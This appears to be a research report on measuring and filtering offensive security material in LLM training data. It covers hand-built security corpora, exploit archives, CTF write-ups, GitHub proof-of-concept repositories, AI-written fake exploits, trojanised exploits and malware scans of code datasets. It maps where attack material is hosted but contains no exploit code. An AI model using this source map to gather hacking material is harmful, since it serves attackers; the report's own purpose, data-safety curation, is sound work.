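The classifiers that searched FineWeb gave each page a single security score, so their counts can't separate exploits from password advice. Teams that collect security text by hand do record its sources, and their collections contain far more text from vulnerability records, company pages and standards than from attack guides and competition write-ups. The best-known guides, write-up collections and exploit archives hold roughly 70 to 170 million tokens, at most 0.001 percent of FineWeb's size. Personal blogs, forums and code-hosting sites hold an unknown amount of further material.

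### What the hand-built collections contain

Suryanto and colleagues divided their hand-picked text into RedSage-Seed, which they sorted by topic, and RedSage-Dump, which is larger and unsorted. Yu and colleagues assembled Primus-Seed before they searched FineWeb. The table lists the main sources in all three collections. It lists the company pages from Primus-Seed only once, although RedSage-Dump also contains a copy.

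| Source | Documents | Tokens | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Articles, a tutorial blog | 1,384 | 19.3 million | RedSage-Seed |
| CTF write-ups by the blogger 0xdf | 596 | 11.0 million | RedSage-Seed |
| Null Byte, a site with hacking tutorials | 1,002 | 4.4 million | RedSage-Seed |
| HackTricks, a handbook of attack techniques | 1,050 | 3.1 million | RedSage-Seed |
| Manuals for Kali Linux, a system for penetration testers | 1,023 | 6.3 million | RedSage-Seed |
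| Catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques | 3,590 | 10.0 million | RedSage-Seed |
| Vulnerability records | 559,054 | 98.0 million | Primus-Seed |
| Vulnerability records | 194,134 | 60.2 million | RedSage-Dump |
| Security companies' websites | 76,919 | 65.8 million | Primus-Seed |
| US government standards and guidelines | 1,015 | 30.2 million | RedSage-Dump |
| Security news | 13,959 | 20.0 million | RedSage-Dump |
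| Security blogs and news | 2,946 | 9.8 million | Primus-Seed |
| Wikipedia articles on security | 6,636 | 9.6 million | Primus-Seed |
| Computing tutorials | 160,355 | 318.5 million | RedSage-Dump |
| Technical standards for the internet | 9,674 | 203.1 million | RedSage-Dump |

The first four rows cover the 4,032 documents that Suryanto and colleagues labelled as offensive skills. They contain 37.8 million tokens, equal to about 0.0002 percent of the 17.2 trillion tokens in FineWeb. These documents are only a sample, because the researchers chose a few large, well-regarded sources and did not try to collect every attack guide on the web. The team also left out books and anything else that isn't freely accessible. Counting the Kali Linux manuals as attack material would raise the total to 44 million tokens.

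These documents make up about 4 percent of the whole RedSage collection. The share is low largely because more than 60 percent of the collection's tokens come from computing tutorials and internet standards, most of which have little to do with attack or defence. Without those two sources, the offensive share would be 11.5 percent. In RedSage-Seed alone, it is 25 percent.

Attack guides also tend to be long. The write-ups average about 18,500 tokens and the hacking articles about 13,900, compared with 700 for a typical FineWeb document and 310 for one of RedSage's vulnerability records. The vulnerability records outnumber the offensive documents 48 to 1 but hold only 1.6 times as much text. A filter that misses one write-up leaves in as much text as if it had missed about 60 vulnerability records.

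Primus-Seed has no category for exploits or competition write-ups. Vulnerability records account for half of its tokens and company websites for another third, including product descriptions, company profiles and answers to customers' questions. The company's analysts took some of their material from underground forums and from honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks, but the collection probably contains few long attack guides. The Primus classifier was trained on this collection to recognize security text, so it may have been more likely to miss such guides in FineWeb than other security text.

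Two further collections show how much the mix of sources depends on a team's purpose. For *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) wanted a small set of reliable sources, mainly for defenders. They gathered 64.7 million tokens, 37 percent of them from vulnerability records. For *CySecBERT*, Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues (2022) wanted a variety of writing styles. Their 528 million tokens are split almost evenly between Twitter posts, 38 security blogs and papers from a research archive, and vulnerability descriptions add only 12 million.

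Sizes from different teams are only roughly comparable. The Wikipedia selections in Primus-Seed and RedSage-Seed both contain 6,636 articles, so they are probably the same selection, but Suryanto and colleagues count 15.3 million tokens and Yu and colleagues count 9.6 million. Teams divide text into tokens differently and keep different amounts of page markup. They also split documents differently. Ovadia and colleagues have 16,827 documents from the US standards agency, while Suryanto and colleagues have 1,015 that together contain four times as much text.

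### The size of the public archives

More recent figures come from *HackerSignal* (Ampel and Samtani, 2026), which combined text from 64 public sources between January and April 2026. The table adds counts of modules from Metasploit, a penetration-testing program with ready-made attack code, and of competition write-ups from *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a project that uses them to train models. Most of the token figures are estimates, converted from Ampel and Samtani's word counts at four tokens for every three words.

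| Source | Size | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database | 340,536 | 21 million |
| Exploit archives | 46,653 documents | 15 million |
| Published reports from bug-bounty programs, which pay people who report flaws | 9,453 | 2.4 million |
| CTF write-ups from the website CTFtime | 6,188 | 18–114 million |
| Metasploit | 6,168 modules | Unknown |
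| Hacker forums | 6.97 million posts | 570 million |

The 340,536 descriptions of publicly listed vulnerabilities average 47 words each and would total about 21 million tokens. With as much surrounding detail as in RedSage's records, they would total about 106 million. The classifiers flagged billions of tokens in FineWeb, so most security text on the web must be something other than these records.

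Yu and colleagues gathered 559,054 vulnerability records for Primus-Seed, more than the 340,536 that Ampel and Samtani found in the national database at least a year later. Primus-Seed must therefore include records from other databases or several entries for the same flaw.

Exploit-DB, the best-known exploit archive, has more than 50,000 entries. Ampel and Samtani combined it with 0day.today, Packet Storm and two smaller archives, but their corpus has fewer exploit documents than Exploit-DB alone, so it can't be complete. Code also usually takes more tokens per word than prose. For both reasons, an estimate of 15 million tokens is probably too low.

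Some exploits in Exploit-DB are also available elsewhere, because OffSec, a company that trains penetration testers, gathers them from mailing lists and other public sources as well as from direct submissions, according to its *About The Exploit Database*. The security company VulnCheck compared Exploit-DB with 0day.today in 2023 and observed that both hold exploits that have long since disappeared elsewhere. It also noted that many exploit authors may be moving to GitHub, so the archives could hold a shrinking share of new exploits.

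Metasploit grows slowly. Rapid7's *Vulnerability & Exploit Database* listed 6,066 modules in mid-2025, and Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* reports 139 new modules for the year and 66 contributors to the project. Metasploit classes 1,327 of its modules as auxiliary, a category separate from exploits that includes scanning and administrative tools.

The estimate for competition write-ups is the most uncertain. *Cyber-Zero* covers 4,610 tasks from 543 competitions held between 2017 and 2025. Its dataset has 6,188 write-ups after cleaning and removing competitions that appear in tests of AI models, so CTFtime has more. Those 6,188 would total 18 million tokens if they are about as long as a HackTricks page, or 114 million if they are as long as the write-ups in RedSage-Seed.

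Write-ups are also unusually instructive. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) notes that participants often record the flaw, the tools they used, the dead ends they met and the final steps. A vulnerability record usually includes the flaw but none of the rest.

The hacker forums have by far the most text but may contain little attack instruction for their size. Just over half of the posts come from dark-web markets, where much of the talk is about buying and selling. Many posts are very short replies, and at most about a quarter of all forum posts contain even one of the security keywords that Ampel and Samtani looked for.

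PayloadsAllTheThings, a popular GitHub repository of example attack inputs, has no published token count. Suryanto and colleagues used it but did not list its size separately.

RedSage's offensive documents, the exploit archives and the CTFtime write-ups together contain between 71 and 167 million tokens. Security text in FineWeb appeared about six times on average before Primus removed the duplicates. If these sources were copied as often, they could account for up to 1 billion tokens of FineWeb, or 0.006 percent. This estimate leaves out the forums, Metasploit and all the smaller blogs, but it may also count some material that FineWeb's rules against code and short lines removed.

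A search for CVE identifiers would not find most of this material. Ampel and Samtani found an identifier in only 10.5 percent of the exploit-archive documents, 6.5 percent of the bug-bounty reports, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the forum posts.

### Finding security sites through their links

The named archives can't show how many smaller security sites there are. In *Cybersecurity Data Extraction from Common Crawl*, Mahara (2025) looked for these sites by studying which websites link to each other, without reading any pages, and called the resulting dataset Alpha-Root.

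Common Crawl publishes a graph of the web in which each node is a domain, such as github.com. Two domains are connected if any page on one links to a page on the other. The graph has more than 100 million domains and 1.8 billion connections. Security sites tend to link to each other, so they should form a cluster.

Mahara searched for such clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which tries to group domains so that there are many more connections inside the groups than chance would produce. Suppose that one domain has a connections, another has b, and the whole graph has m. If the connections fell at random, the expected number between the two domains would be about

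ab / 2m

For each pair of domains in the same group, the algorithm's score rises by the actual number of connections minus the expected number. For example, if a graph has 10,000 connections and two small security blogs in the same group have 10 and 20 of them, the expected number between the blogs is 10 × 20 / 20,000, or 0.01, so a link between them adds 0.99 to the score. If the first blog also links to a popular site with 2,000 connections, the expected number is 10 × 2,000 / 20,000, or 1, so that link adds nothing, which reflects the fact that a link to a site that so many sites link to is no evidence of a shared subject.

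Mahara used a list of known security domains to pick out the right cluster, then looked up the addresses of its 72.8 million pages in Common Crawl's index. Amazon's servers, which store the crawls, limited him to 30 requests a second, so downloading everything would have taken at least a month. Instead, he checked which of the pages were in FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb that a classifier had selected for educational value. This took eight hours and found about 2.8 million pages with 3 billion tokens. After deduplication, 714 million tokens remained, or 24 percent.

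The 3 billion tokens are 0.23 percent of FineWeb-Edu, which falls between the shares that the two classifiers found in FineWeb. But this figure measures something different, because it includes every page on the selected domains, whatever its subject, and leaves out security pages on all other domains. Mahara had planned to check the pages with a classifier but lacked the computing power.

He offers two pieces of evidence that the domains are well chosen, and both are weak. The first is that 9,250 of the 15,240 domains in Alpha-Root also occur in the Primus dataset. A single page is enough for a domain to count as shared, so the overlap is little evidence about the rest of its pages. The other 5,990 domains are more informative. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so the Primus classifier should have scored most of their pages too, yet the final dataset contains no pages from these domains,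 even with a lenient threshold. Deduplication may explain some of these absences, because it can remove a page from one domain and keep a copy from another. Still, many of the 5,990 domains may not be about security.

The second is a test on 100 multiple-choice questions about computer security. Small models that Mahara trained on Alpha-Root got between 25 and 38 percent right, about the same as a model trained on Primus data. But the model with no extra training got between 26 and 37 percent right, and guessing would get 25 percent. None of the training had a clear effect, so we can't tell from this test whether the sites were a good choice.

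### Blocking whole websites

A developer can use a list of domains to reject pages by address, without running a classifier on the text. This looks promising for the material in the first table, because almost all of RedSage's offensive text comes from four websites. A list of six domains, those four plus Exploit-DB and CTFtime, would cover most of the 71 to 167 million tokens counted above.

However, the concentration partly results from how people collect data. A team that picks sources by hand will choose large sites, because each site takes effort to download and clean. Bayer and colleagues got 169 million tokens from only 38 blogs for the same reason. Thousands of people may have published one or two write-ups each on their own websites, and these would be missing from every hand-built collection.

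Nobody has published a breakdown by domain of the security pages found in FineWeb, but one could be made from the documents released from RedSage's search, which include their web addresses. It would show how many domains a list needs to cover half or nine tenths of the flagged text. Doing the same for attack guides would first require separating them from the other security pages.

A longer list would also remove more harmless text. Blocking every domain in Alpha-Root would remove 3 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, nearly 80 times the size of RedSage's offensive sample. Even security blogs publish a lot that isn't about specific attacks. Ovadia and colleagues collected 7,916 posts from security blogs and used a language model to keep those that were in English and directly about threats, attackers or incidents, which left 2,995.

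#### General hosts

Some of the most useful attack material is on websites that a developer can't block without losing too much other data. PayloadsAllTheThings and Metasploit are on GitHub, along with most of the world's public code. Write-ups appear on blogging platforms such as Medium, and people discuss attack techniques on Reddit and StackExchange. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists five archives of competition tasks, two of which are on GitHub and a third on the note-taking service Notion.

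Mahara's method has the same limitation. Each domain is a single node in the graph, and the algorithm puts each node in exactly one group, so either all of GitHub is in the security cluster or none of it is. Blocking individual accounts or repositories would be more precise, but someone would have to find them first, and many exploits on GitHub are in their own small repositories.

For general hosts, a developer therefore needs a filter that examines the text. About two thirds of the tokens in the collection by Bayer and colleagues come from Twitter and the research archive, and a list of security domains would have caught none of them. Most of that text is not offensive, though, and the team chose these two sources deliberately, so the proportion on the web could be quite different.

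#### Mirrors and translations

A blocklist of domains also misses copies hosted elsewhere. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language security model whose training data include 2,385 translated entries from Exploit-DB. Its developers took them from a complete mirror of the archive on GitLab, a code-hosting site, so blocking exploit-db.com would not have excluded them. Exploits first posted to a mailing list can also remain in that list's own archive.

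Deduplication finds some of these copies if a developer runs it before blocking and records which pages matched. If a page on a blocked domain has a near-identical copy elsewhere, the developer can remove both. Deduplication misses translations, which share almost no five-word sequences with the original. The same Spanish project maintains 50,601 translated vulnerability records.

#### Other languages

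Lists compiled by English speakers are likely to miss sites in other languages. Ampel and Samtani's forum data includes 1.8 million posts from Antichat, a Russian forum that is its second-largest source, and 280,000 from a Persian forum. Of the 1,964 forum posts that mention a CVE identifier, 30 percent are largely in Cyrillic script. The vocabulary of the Russian and Persian forums overlaps with that of the English ones by less than 6 percent, so a search for English security terms would miss most of their posts.

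Links don't depend on language, so Mahara's method could in principle find such sites. But sites in different languages probably link to each other less often than sites in the same language do, and a search that starts from English-language domains may never reach the Russian or Chinese cluster. There are not even partial counts for Chinese. Ampel and Samtani mention Chinese posts in their corpus without saying how many, and *XekRung Technical Report*, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives no sizes for its sources.

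These gaps matter little for FineWeb, whose language filter removes most non-English pages. But they do matter for developers who train on many languages, because a model can use what it learned from a Russian guide to answer a question in English.

#### Sites that block crawlers, and rewritten text

Mahara noticed that several security websites, including the news site BleepingComputer, no longer allow Common Crawl's crawler to visit. If the crawler obeys the ban, future crawls will not include their new pages, but older snapshots still contain the pages collected before it.

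Text that a language model has rewritten is harder to trace because it no longer includes the original's web address. Ovadia and colleagues had a model turn their 64.7 million tokens into 936 million tokens of explanations, paraphrases, and questions and answers. Suryanto and colleagues similarly turned their offensive documents into 38,870 conversations with 52.3 million tokens, which they released with the rest of their data. A developer who downloads those conversations gets material from HackTricks and Null Byte without visiting either website.

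## How many exploit repositories are on GitHub, and how many are distinct and real?

Researchers at Leiden University found 87,832 public GitHub repositories that name a CVE from 2016 to 2024. About 85 percent are forks, and the collection has 19,988 distinct versions. Many of those contain no exploit. There are probably between 7,000 and 12,000 separately published repositories with real attack material, or one for every 7 to 13 in the raw count.

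### How the Leiden team searched

El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya made their first count in *How security professionals are being attacked* (2022). In April 2022 they searched GitHub for the identifiers of CVEs from 2017 to 2021, in several spellings, and downloaded the results. After discarding 172 unrelated repositories, they had 47,313. They wanted to know how often an exploit attacks the person who runs it, and reported signs of malicious intent in 4,893 repositories (10.3 percent). A 2023 revision of the paper replaced this figure with 899 of 47,285 (1.9 percent).

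Robin The's master's thesis, *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub* (2026), extended the search to CVEs from 2016 to 2024, using only the first part of the identifier, such as "CVE-2021". GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the thesis software split each year's search by repository creation date, into periods as short as half a month where necessary. For 2022, searching with an ordinary hyphen found 11,405 repositories, and searching with a longer dash found 7,831. Robin The took one snapshot in spring 2024 and a second, limited to CVEs from 2024, that August.

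GitHub searches each repository's name, description and README, the file that introduces a project. A match shows only that one of these mentions a CVE. The repository may contain an exploit, a fix, a script that checks whether a system has the flaw, or a deliberately vulnerable program for practice. The search also misses exploits whose authors never mention a CVE, including many collections organised by attack technique.

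In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) merged the 2022 snapshot with the two from 2024, which gave 92,602 repositories and 20,423 distinct versions. They warn that GitHub's search is unreliable and that they probably missed some repositories, citing the low overlap between their snapshots. But adding the 2022 snapshot, which contained 9,392 distinct versions, to the other two raised the total by only about 400. The 2024 searches must have found nearly everything the 2022 search did, so the overlap seems to be high for the older CVEs.

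### Forks and exact copies

The thesis and *SecurePoC* give several different counts for nearly the same collection.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs of a repository and a CVE it names (*SecurePoC*) | 185,801 |
| Repositories (*SecurePoC*) | 92,602 |
| Repositories (thesis) | 87,832 |
| Forks among them | 74,688 |
| Originals among them | 13,144 |
| Distinct versions | 19,988 |

The first row is so large because some repositories list many CVEs. In the thesis collection, 11,091 repositories list more than one, and each counts once for every CVE it lists.

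The team looked for copies by packing the latest version of each repository's main branch into an archive file and computing the file's SHA-256 hash. Unlike MinHash, SHA-256 can't recognise near-copies, because changing a single character gives a completely different hash. The count of 19,988 distinct versions therefore excludes only exact copies.

This explains how there can be more distinct versions than originals. At least 6,844 of the distinct versions exist only in forks, even if no two originals are alike. Some fork owners changed the code, but an unchanged fork can also become distinct when the author updates the original, because the fork keeps the old version. In 2022, El Yadmani and colleagues compared forks with their originals using software that detects plagiarism in code. Among pairs with any measurable similarity and no sign of malicious code in either repository, the median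 similarity was 100 percent.

The 13,144 originals are therefore a better estimate of how many exploits people published separately. Even this count may be too high, because GitHub labels a repository as a fork only if its owner used the fork button. If someone downloads an exploit and uploads it again, the copy is counted as an original.

Each distinct version appears 4.4 times in the collection on average. Security text in FineWeb appeared about six times before the Primus team removed duplicates, so repetition inflates counts of web pages and code repositories to a similar degree.

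#### Fork families

Robin The also grouped the repositories into "fork families", each made up of an original, its forks, the forks of those forks, and so on. A single repository without forks doesn't count as a family. The collection has 6,124 families, with a median of four repositories and an average of about 13. One in twenty has about 50 or more, and the largest has 1,081.

Each family can contain only one original, so at least 7,020 of the 13,144 originals, more than half, have no fork in the collection. A small number have hundreds. In the 2022 study, at least three quarters of the repositories had no stars and no forks, so a data filter that required either as a sign of quality would remove most of them, whether or not they contained working exploits.

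Nearly all families (99.6 percent) cover CVEs from a single year, which suggests that people copy exploits much more often than they adapt them to new flaws. Some owners rename their copies after a different CVE. For example, several forks of a repository for CVE-2017-10271 are named CVE-2017-10272, but their contents are identical to the original's. There are 756 CVEs that appear only in forks. Of 70 such repositories checked, 46 named a related flaw, often the one with the next CVE number, and 24 named an unrelated or nonexistent one.

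The collection's CVE count is therefore inflated too. The repositories name 6,531 CVEs, but only 5,775 of them appear in originals. About 6,200 of the 6,531 have an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, which is roughly 3 percent of its entries for those years.

Forks also preserve material after its author removes it. The Leiden team found that a well-known European security company had shared a repository containing a malicious program. The company later deleted the program, but it remained in a fork. By March 2025, 7,850 of the 92,602 repositories in *SecurePoC* had gone offline. GitHub had removed only seven of them, five for breaking its rules and two after copyright complaints. A training set built from an older archive can still contain repositories that have since gone offline.

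### Size and language

Most of the repositories are small. Robin The found in a sample that the smallest usually contain one or a few scripts, and that images, PDFs and other non-code files often make up much of the largest. *SecurePoC* reports the length of repositories that the team's software had flagged for closer inspection. Half have 414 or fewer lines of readable text and code, a quarter have 107 or fewer, and the longest has 28.8 million.

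The programming language depends heavily on whether one counts forks. GitHub assigns no language to 71 percent of the whole collection, mainly because it does not analyse unchanged forks. The originals give a clearer picture:

| Main language | Originals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 4,262 | 32% |
| None detected | 3,894 | 30% |
| C | 981 | 7% |
| Java | 740 | 6% |
| Shell | 675 | 5% |
| All others | 2,592 | 20% |

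The original repositories with no listed language probably contain little or no code that GitHub recognises. Some may be labelled as exploits but contain none, and others may explain an attack in words, which can be just as instructive as a script.

### A few flaws and a few accounts

The most famous vulnerabilities account for a large part of the collection. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used component that records what a program does, appears in 4,669 repositories. BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop feature of Windows, appears in 2,597. Most of these repositories are copies. Only 408 of those for Log4Shell and 129 of those for BlueKeep are originals.

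Removing forks thus eliminates more than 90 percent of the repositories for Log4Shell, but it leaves hundreds that cover the same flaw. Deduplication may not remove these, because their code may differ even if they demonstrate the same attack. A filter that misses a tenth of them would still leave about 40 repositories, and a model could learn about the flaw from any of them. Most vulnerabilities, however, have no repository on GitHub.

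Forks are also more likely than originals to concern severe flaws. When each CVE is counted once for every repository that names it, flaws rated "high" or "critical" account for 91 percent of mentions in forks and 83 percent in originals.

The 87,832 repositories belong to 31,302 accounts. Half of the accounts own one repository each, the largest owns 2,759, and the top ten own 7.2 percent of the total. These figures include forks, so they don't support Robin The's conclusion that a small group publishes most of the original exploits. One account has repositories in 2,660 fork families, which looks more like bulk copying than writing exploits. Ownership of the original repositories could be more or less concentrated than these figures suggest.

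Blocking the ten largest accounts would remove about 6,300 repositories, but it would achieve little if most of them are forks, because the originals would remain available elsewhere.

### Repositories without an exploit

The researcher Robin The manually checked 150 repositories, 15 for each of the ten most common programming languages. Twenty of them, or 13 percent, contained no exploit code. They held things such as fixes, vulnerable test programs and decoy systems for recording attacks. Another six contained an exploit in a different language from the one GitHub had assigned.

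All 15 Python repositories in the sample contained an exploit in Python, but six of the 15 JavaScript repositories had either no exploit or one in another language. Since Python is much more common than JavaScript, the simple average across languages overstates the share of repositories without an exploit in their detected language. Weighting each language by its number of originals gives a share of just under 10 percent, including repositories with an exploit in another language. The sample left out repositories without a detected language, which are probably much more likely to lack an exploit.

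VulnCheck, which sells exploit data, applies a stricter test, in which its researchers review public exploits and decide which to include in its database. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that they reviewed roughly 20,000 exploits and vulnerability write-ups in 2025, and more than 17,800 in 2026 by mid-August. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 40 percent higher than the 2025 total. These totals include material from outside GitHub, which provides only 14 to 20 percent of the exploit code that the company tracks in a given year.

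The reviewers accepted about 51 percent of GitHub exploits over the previous couple of years, but only about 45 percent so far in 2026. They most often reject a repository because it contains no exploit. Some of these repositories are empty placeholders, some only summarise the vulnerability, and some check for the flaw without exploiting it. The second most common reason is that a language model wrote the code and it does not work as described. The reviewers also reject forks and repositories that contain malware, obfuscated code, or a link to a site that asks for payment.

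#### AI-written fakes

Fake exploits written by AI have increased in 2026 and are now common for any vulnerability that gets a lot of attention. Peterson describes one for a flaw in libssh2, a software library for secure connections. Someone had published a real proof of concept the day after disclosure, and imitations followed. The fake repeats the official description at much greater length and adds code that looks plausible at a glance but omits a step needed to reach the flaw. Peterson suggests people publish such repositories to spread disinformation, gain attention or improve their CVs.

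Fakes of this kind could distort a measurement of offensive material more than empty repositories do. They use the vocabulary of exploits and include code, so a classifier trained on real examples might well count them. A developer loses nothing of value by filtering them out, but still has to scan them. If they stay in the training data, they give the model wrong information about how the attack works, which could make it slightly worse at hacking.

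The number of real exploits is probably still growing. If VulnCheck's reviews of GitHub repositories grew 40 percent, as its reviews did overall, it would have accepted about 24 percent more repositories than in 2025, even with the lower acceptance rate.

VulnCheck sells checked exploits, so it benefits commercially from findings that make customers distrust free ones. Nobody outside the company has repeated the reviews. Its acceptance rate could still be consistent with the Leiden sample, in which around 90 percent of repositories contained an exploit. That sample covers older repositories with recognisable code, which were checked only for the presence of an exploit. VulnCheck also rejects code that is fake, malicious or copied, and its 2026 figure covers a period with many more AI-written repositories.

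### Malicious repositories

Some repositories contain hidden code that attacks the person who runs it. Attackers use them to target security researchers and penetration testers, who often run unfamiliar code in a hurry. The Leiden team's first estimate, that 10.3 percent of repositories were malicious, was too high partly because signs of a hidden attack are hard to distinguish from the exploit itself. For example, the team counted a repository as malicious if it contained a blacklisted internet address, but the address could have been part of a usage example.

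Forks also made the count less informative. The team found 41 repositories that hid suspicious code with the same method, and all were related to an experiment by the researcher Curtis Brazzell. He had published decoy exploits to measure how many people would run them without reading the code, and other users had forked his repository 41 times.

For *SecurePoC*, the team removed exact copies first and then ran a tool that searches for suspicious items, such as ready-made programs and web addresses. They estimated the malicious share in three steps:

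- The tool found programs or web addresses in 4,839 of the 19,761 repositories it could analyse.
- An experienced analyst examined a random sample of 312 such repositories and confirmed malicious items in 33, or about 10.5 percent.
- Applied to all 4,839, this rate gives 508 repositories, or 2.5 percent of the distinct versions.

This sample size gives a margin of error of roughly 350 to 680 repositories. El Yadmani and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound because they used strict criteria and left out other warning signs, such as IP addresses and encoded text. They also checked 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged and found no malicious ones.

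In the same sample, virus scanners often wrongly flagged honest exploits as malware. VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many scanners, flagged items in 101 of the 312 repositories, but the analyst confirmed only 33. For programs alone, the analyst confirmed 16 of 172 flags. Many of the others were ordinary hacking tools or exploits that did what their authors said. A developer who used such a scanner to remove only malicious repositories would therefore get many false alarms, though some of those flags would be correct for a developer who also wanted to remove exploits.

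Attackers still use this method. El Yadmani and colleagues tested their tool on 49 malicious repositories from one campaign that became public in December 2024. A more recent campaign has targeted vulnerability researchers with trojanised exploits since late 2025, and its infrastructure was still active in July 2026, when YesWeHack published *Don’t eat the ChocoPoCs!*. Malicious repositories are still a small part of the total, and VulnCheck's reviewers find them regularly but in small numbers.

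A malicious repository that offers a fake exploit can still be offensive material. If it includes the source code of its malware, a model trained on it can learn about attacks, even though the repository doesn't demonstrate the vulnerability in its title.

### How many of the exploits work

A repository can contain a genuine exploit that does not run. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this by hand in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*. They collected 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 platforms, but only 5,444 came from GitHub. More than half came from two bug trackers, websites where users report software faults. The results may therefore not apply directly to GitHub repositories.

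Dang and colleagues randomly selected 150 CVEs with a total of 327 reports. Two groups of security researchers tried to reproduce each vulnerability, first with only the information in the reports and then with any help they could find. The groups compared results and tried again when they disagreed.

| Type of report | CVEs | Worked directly | Worked after extra effort | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
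| Code | 83 | 34 (41%) | 45 (54%) | 4 (5%) |
| Instructions or an input to enter by hand | 67 | 8 (12%) | 31 (46%) | 28 (42%) |
| All | 150 | 42 (28%) | 76 (51%) | 32 (21%) |

The paper gives 51 percent for code that worked directly, but 34 out of 83 is 41 percent.

Reports often left out information, perhaps because their authors assumed readers would know it. In the larger dataset, only 58 percent explained how to trigger the flaw, and fewer than 1 percent explained how to tell whether the exploit had worked. For 27 CVEs, the researchers succeeded by combining several reports. For another 49, they used language models, mostly to fill in missing details and sometimes to diagnose errors or adapt old code. These models were from the GPT-4o generation, so today's much stronger models could probably repair more of the failures.

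This result also shows that an exploit can be usable as training data even if an attacker would need to spend an hour repairing it. A model can still learn from it how the flaw works, and can combine it with other reports on the same flaw, as the researchers did. In 22 of the 32 cases that failed, the main obstacle was setting up the vulnerable software, which was often proprietary or no longer available, so the exploits themselves may have been correct.

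The share of repositories with code that runs immediately therefore underestimates the share a model can learn from. A better criterion is whether a repository contains a genuine description or demonstration of an attack, even an incomplete one.

### How far the raw count exaggerates

Nobody has checked a random sample of the whole Leiden collection against that criterion. The available figures allow three rough estimates, all starting from the 13,144 originals.

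| Repositories included | Share assumed to be real | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All originals | 51%, VulnCheck's acceptance rate before 2026 | 6,700 |
| Only the 9,250 originals with a detected language | 90%, from the Leiden hand check | 8,400 |
| The same, plus all 3,894 originals without a detected language | 90% and 100% | 12,300 |

The first estimate may be too low because VulnCheck's rejections include forks, which had already been removed from the originals. The last is almost certainly too high because it counts every repository without recognised code as explaining an attack. All three leave out forks with real improvements and count unlabelled re-uploads as distinct.

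The raw count of 87,832 is thus about 7 to 13 times the number of distinct, real repositories. Counting every pair of a repository and a CVE roughly doubles that factor. However, a single repository can contain dozens of exploits, and these figures all omit exploits that name no CVE.

The median repository in *SecurePoC* has 414 lines, or roughly 4,000 tokens if a line takes about ten. At that length, 6,700 to 12,300 repositories would hold 28 to 51 million tokens, somewhat less than the 71 to 167 million estimated for the best-known attack guides, write-ups and exploit archives. The true total could be several times larger, because a median doesn't reflect the few very large repositories. The median may also be too high, because it comes from repositories in which the tool had found something suspicious, which is more likely in longer ones.

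## How much malware and exploit code reaches code training sets?

A virus scan of the data for StarCoder2, a family of open code models, flagged 0.009 percent of files as possible malware. The scan probably missed most exploits and most malware source code, but no other large code training set seems to have such a detailed published count. Based on GitHub counts, exploits for named CVEs make up a roughly estimated 0.002 to 0.007 percent of the repositories in The Stack v2. Including malware source code raises the estimate to between 0.004 and 0.03 percent.

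### The StarCoder2 scan

Lozhkov and colleagues scanned their data with ClamAV, a free antivirus program that checks files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware or spam. They added unofficial signatures published by SaneSecurity, except those that SaneSecurity considered likely to cause false alarms. They scanned source files, notebooks, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and issues (discussions of problems in a project). They did not scan the software documentation, research papers, Wikipedia articles and Stack Overflow answers that they also used for training.

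ClamAV flagged 59,442 of 654 million files, about one in 11,000, and the team removed them. They also published the ten signatures that matched most often in the code before filtering, which the table groups by what their names indicate.

| Target of the signatures | Number of signatures | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Basic scripts | 1 | 11,876 |
| JavaScript | 6 | 8,932 |
| Spam | 2 | 2,389 |
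| Malware of no stated type | 1 | 814 |

These ten signatures account for 24,011 matches, equal to 40 percent of the number of files removed. One signature for Visual Basic scripts produced almost half of the matches. Most of the JavaScript signatures are heuristics, which match suspicious features instead of one known sample.

Plain text, HTML, JavaScript and VBScript account for 72 percent of the flagged files. The team did not report checking any by hand, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Some flagged web pages may be ordinary pages that a virus altered on an infected computer before the owner uploaded them, and a model would learn little about attacks from such pages.

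Ordinary filtering would have removed many of these files even without a virus scan. Only 5.2 million of the 90.2 million HTML files in the deduplicated dataset reached the final training set, and the team kept plain-text files only if they had names such as "readme" or "notes". But 81.4 million of the 82.8 million Markdown files remained, and many hacking guides are written in Markdown.

### Scans of other training sets

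The count was much smaller for the first StarCoder model. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that a detection tool on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, marked 654 files as unsafe. (The resemblance to StarCoder2's 654 million files is a coincidence.) The tool was probably ClamAV too, since Hugging Face runs it on every uploaded file, according to its *Malware Scanning* page.

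The StarCoder team removed the 654 files before releasing version 1.2 of The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. They decided not to publish the malicious files, although these might have been useful for security research, so outsiders can't check what the tool found. Li and colleagues warn that undetected malicious code may remain. The changelog in *The Stack* by BigCode, the research collaboration that built both datasets, also describes the removal as "not exhaustive".

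The deduplicated first version of The Stack has 181 million files in 32 popular languages alone, so the 654 files are at most 0.0004 percent of the dataset, one twenty-fifth of the rate that ClamAV found for StarCoder2. The difference may come partly from the data, because the first version excluded code without a licence. The signatures probably matter too, because eight of the ten most frequent in StarCoder2 carry SaneSecurity's name, and their matches equal more than a third of the files removed. Without the additional signatures, the StarCoder2 count could have been much lower.

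IBM also used ClamAV to remove malware from the data for its code models (*Granite Code Models*, 2024), but it does not seem to have published a count of what it removed.

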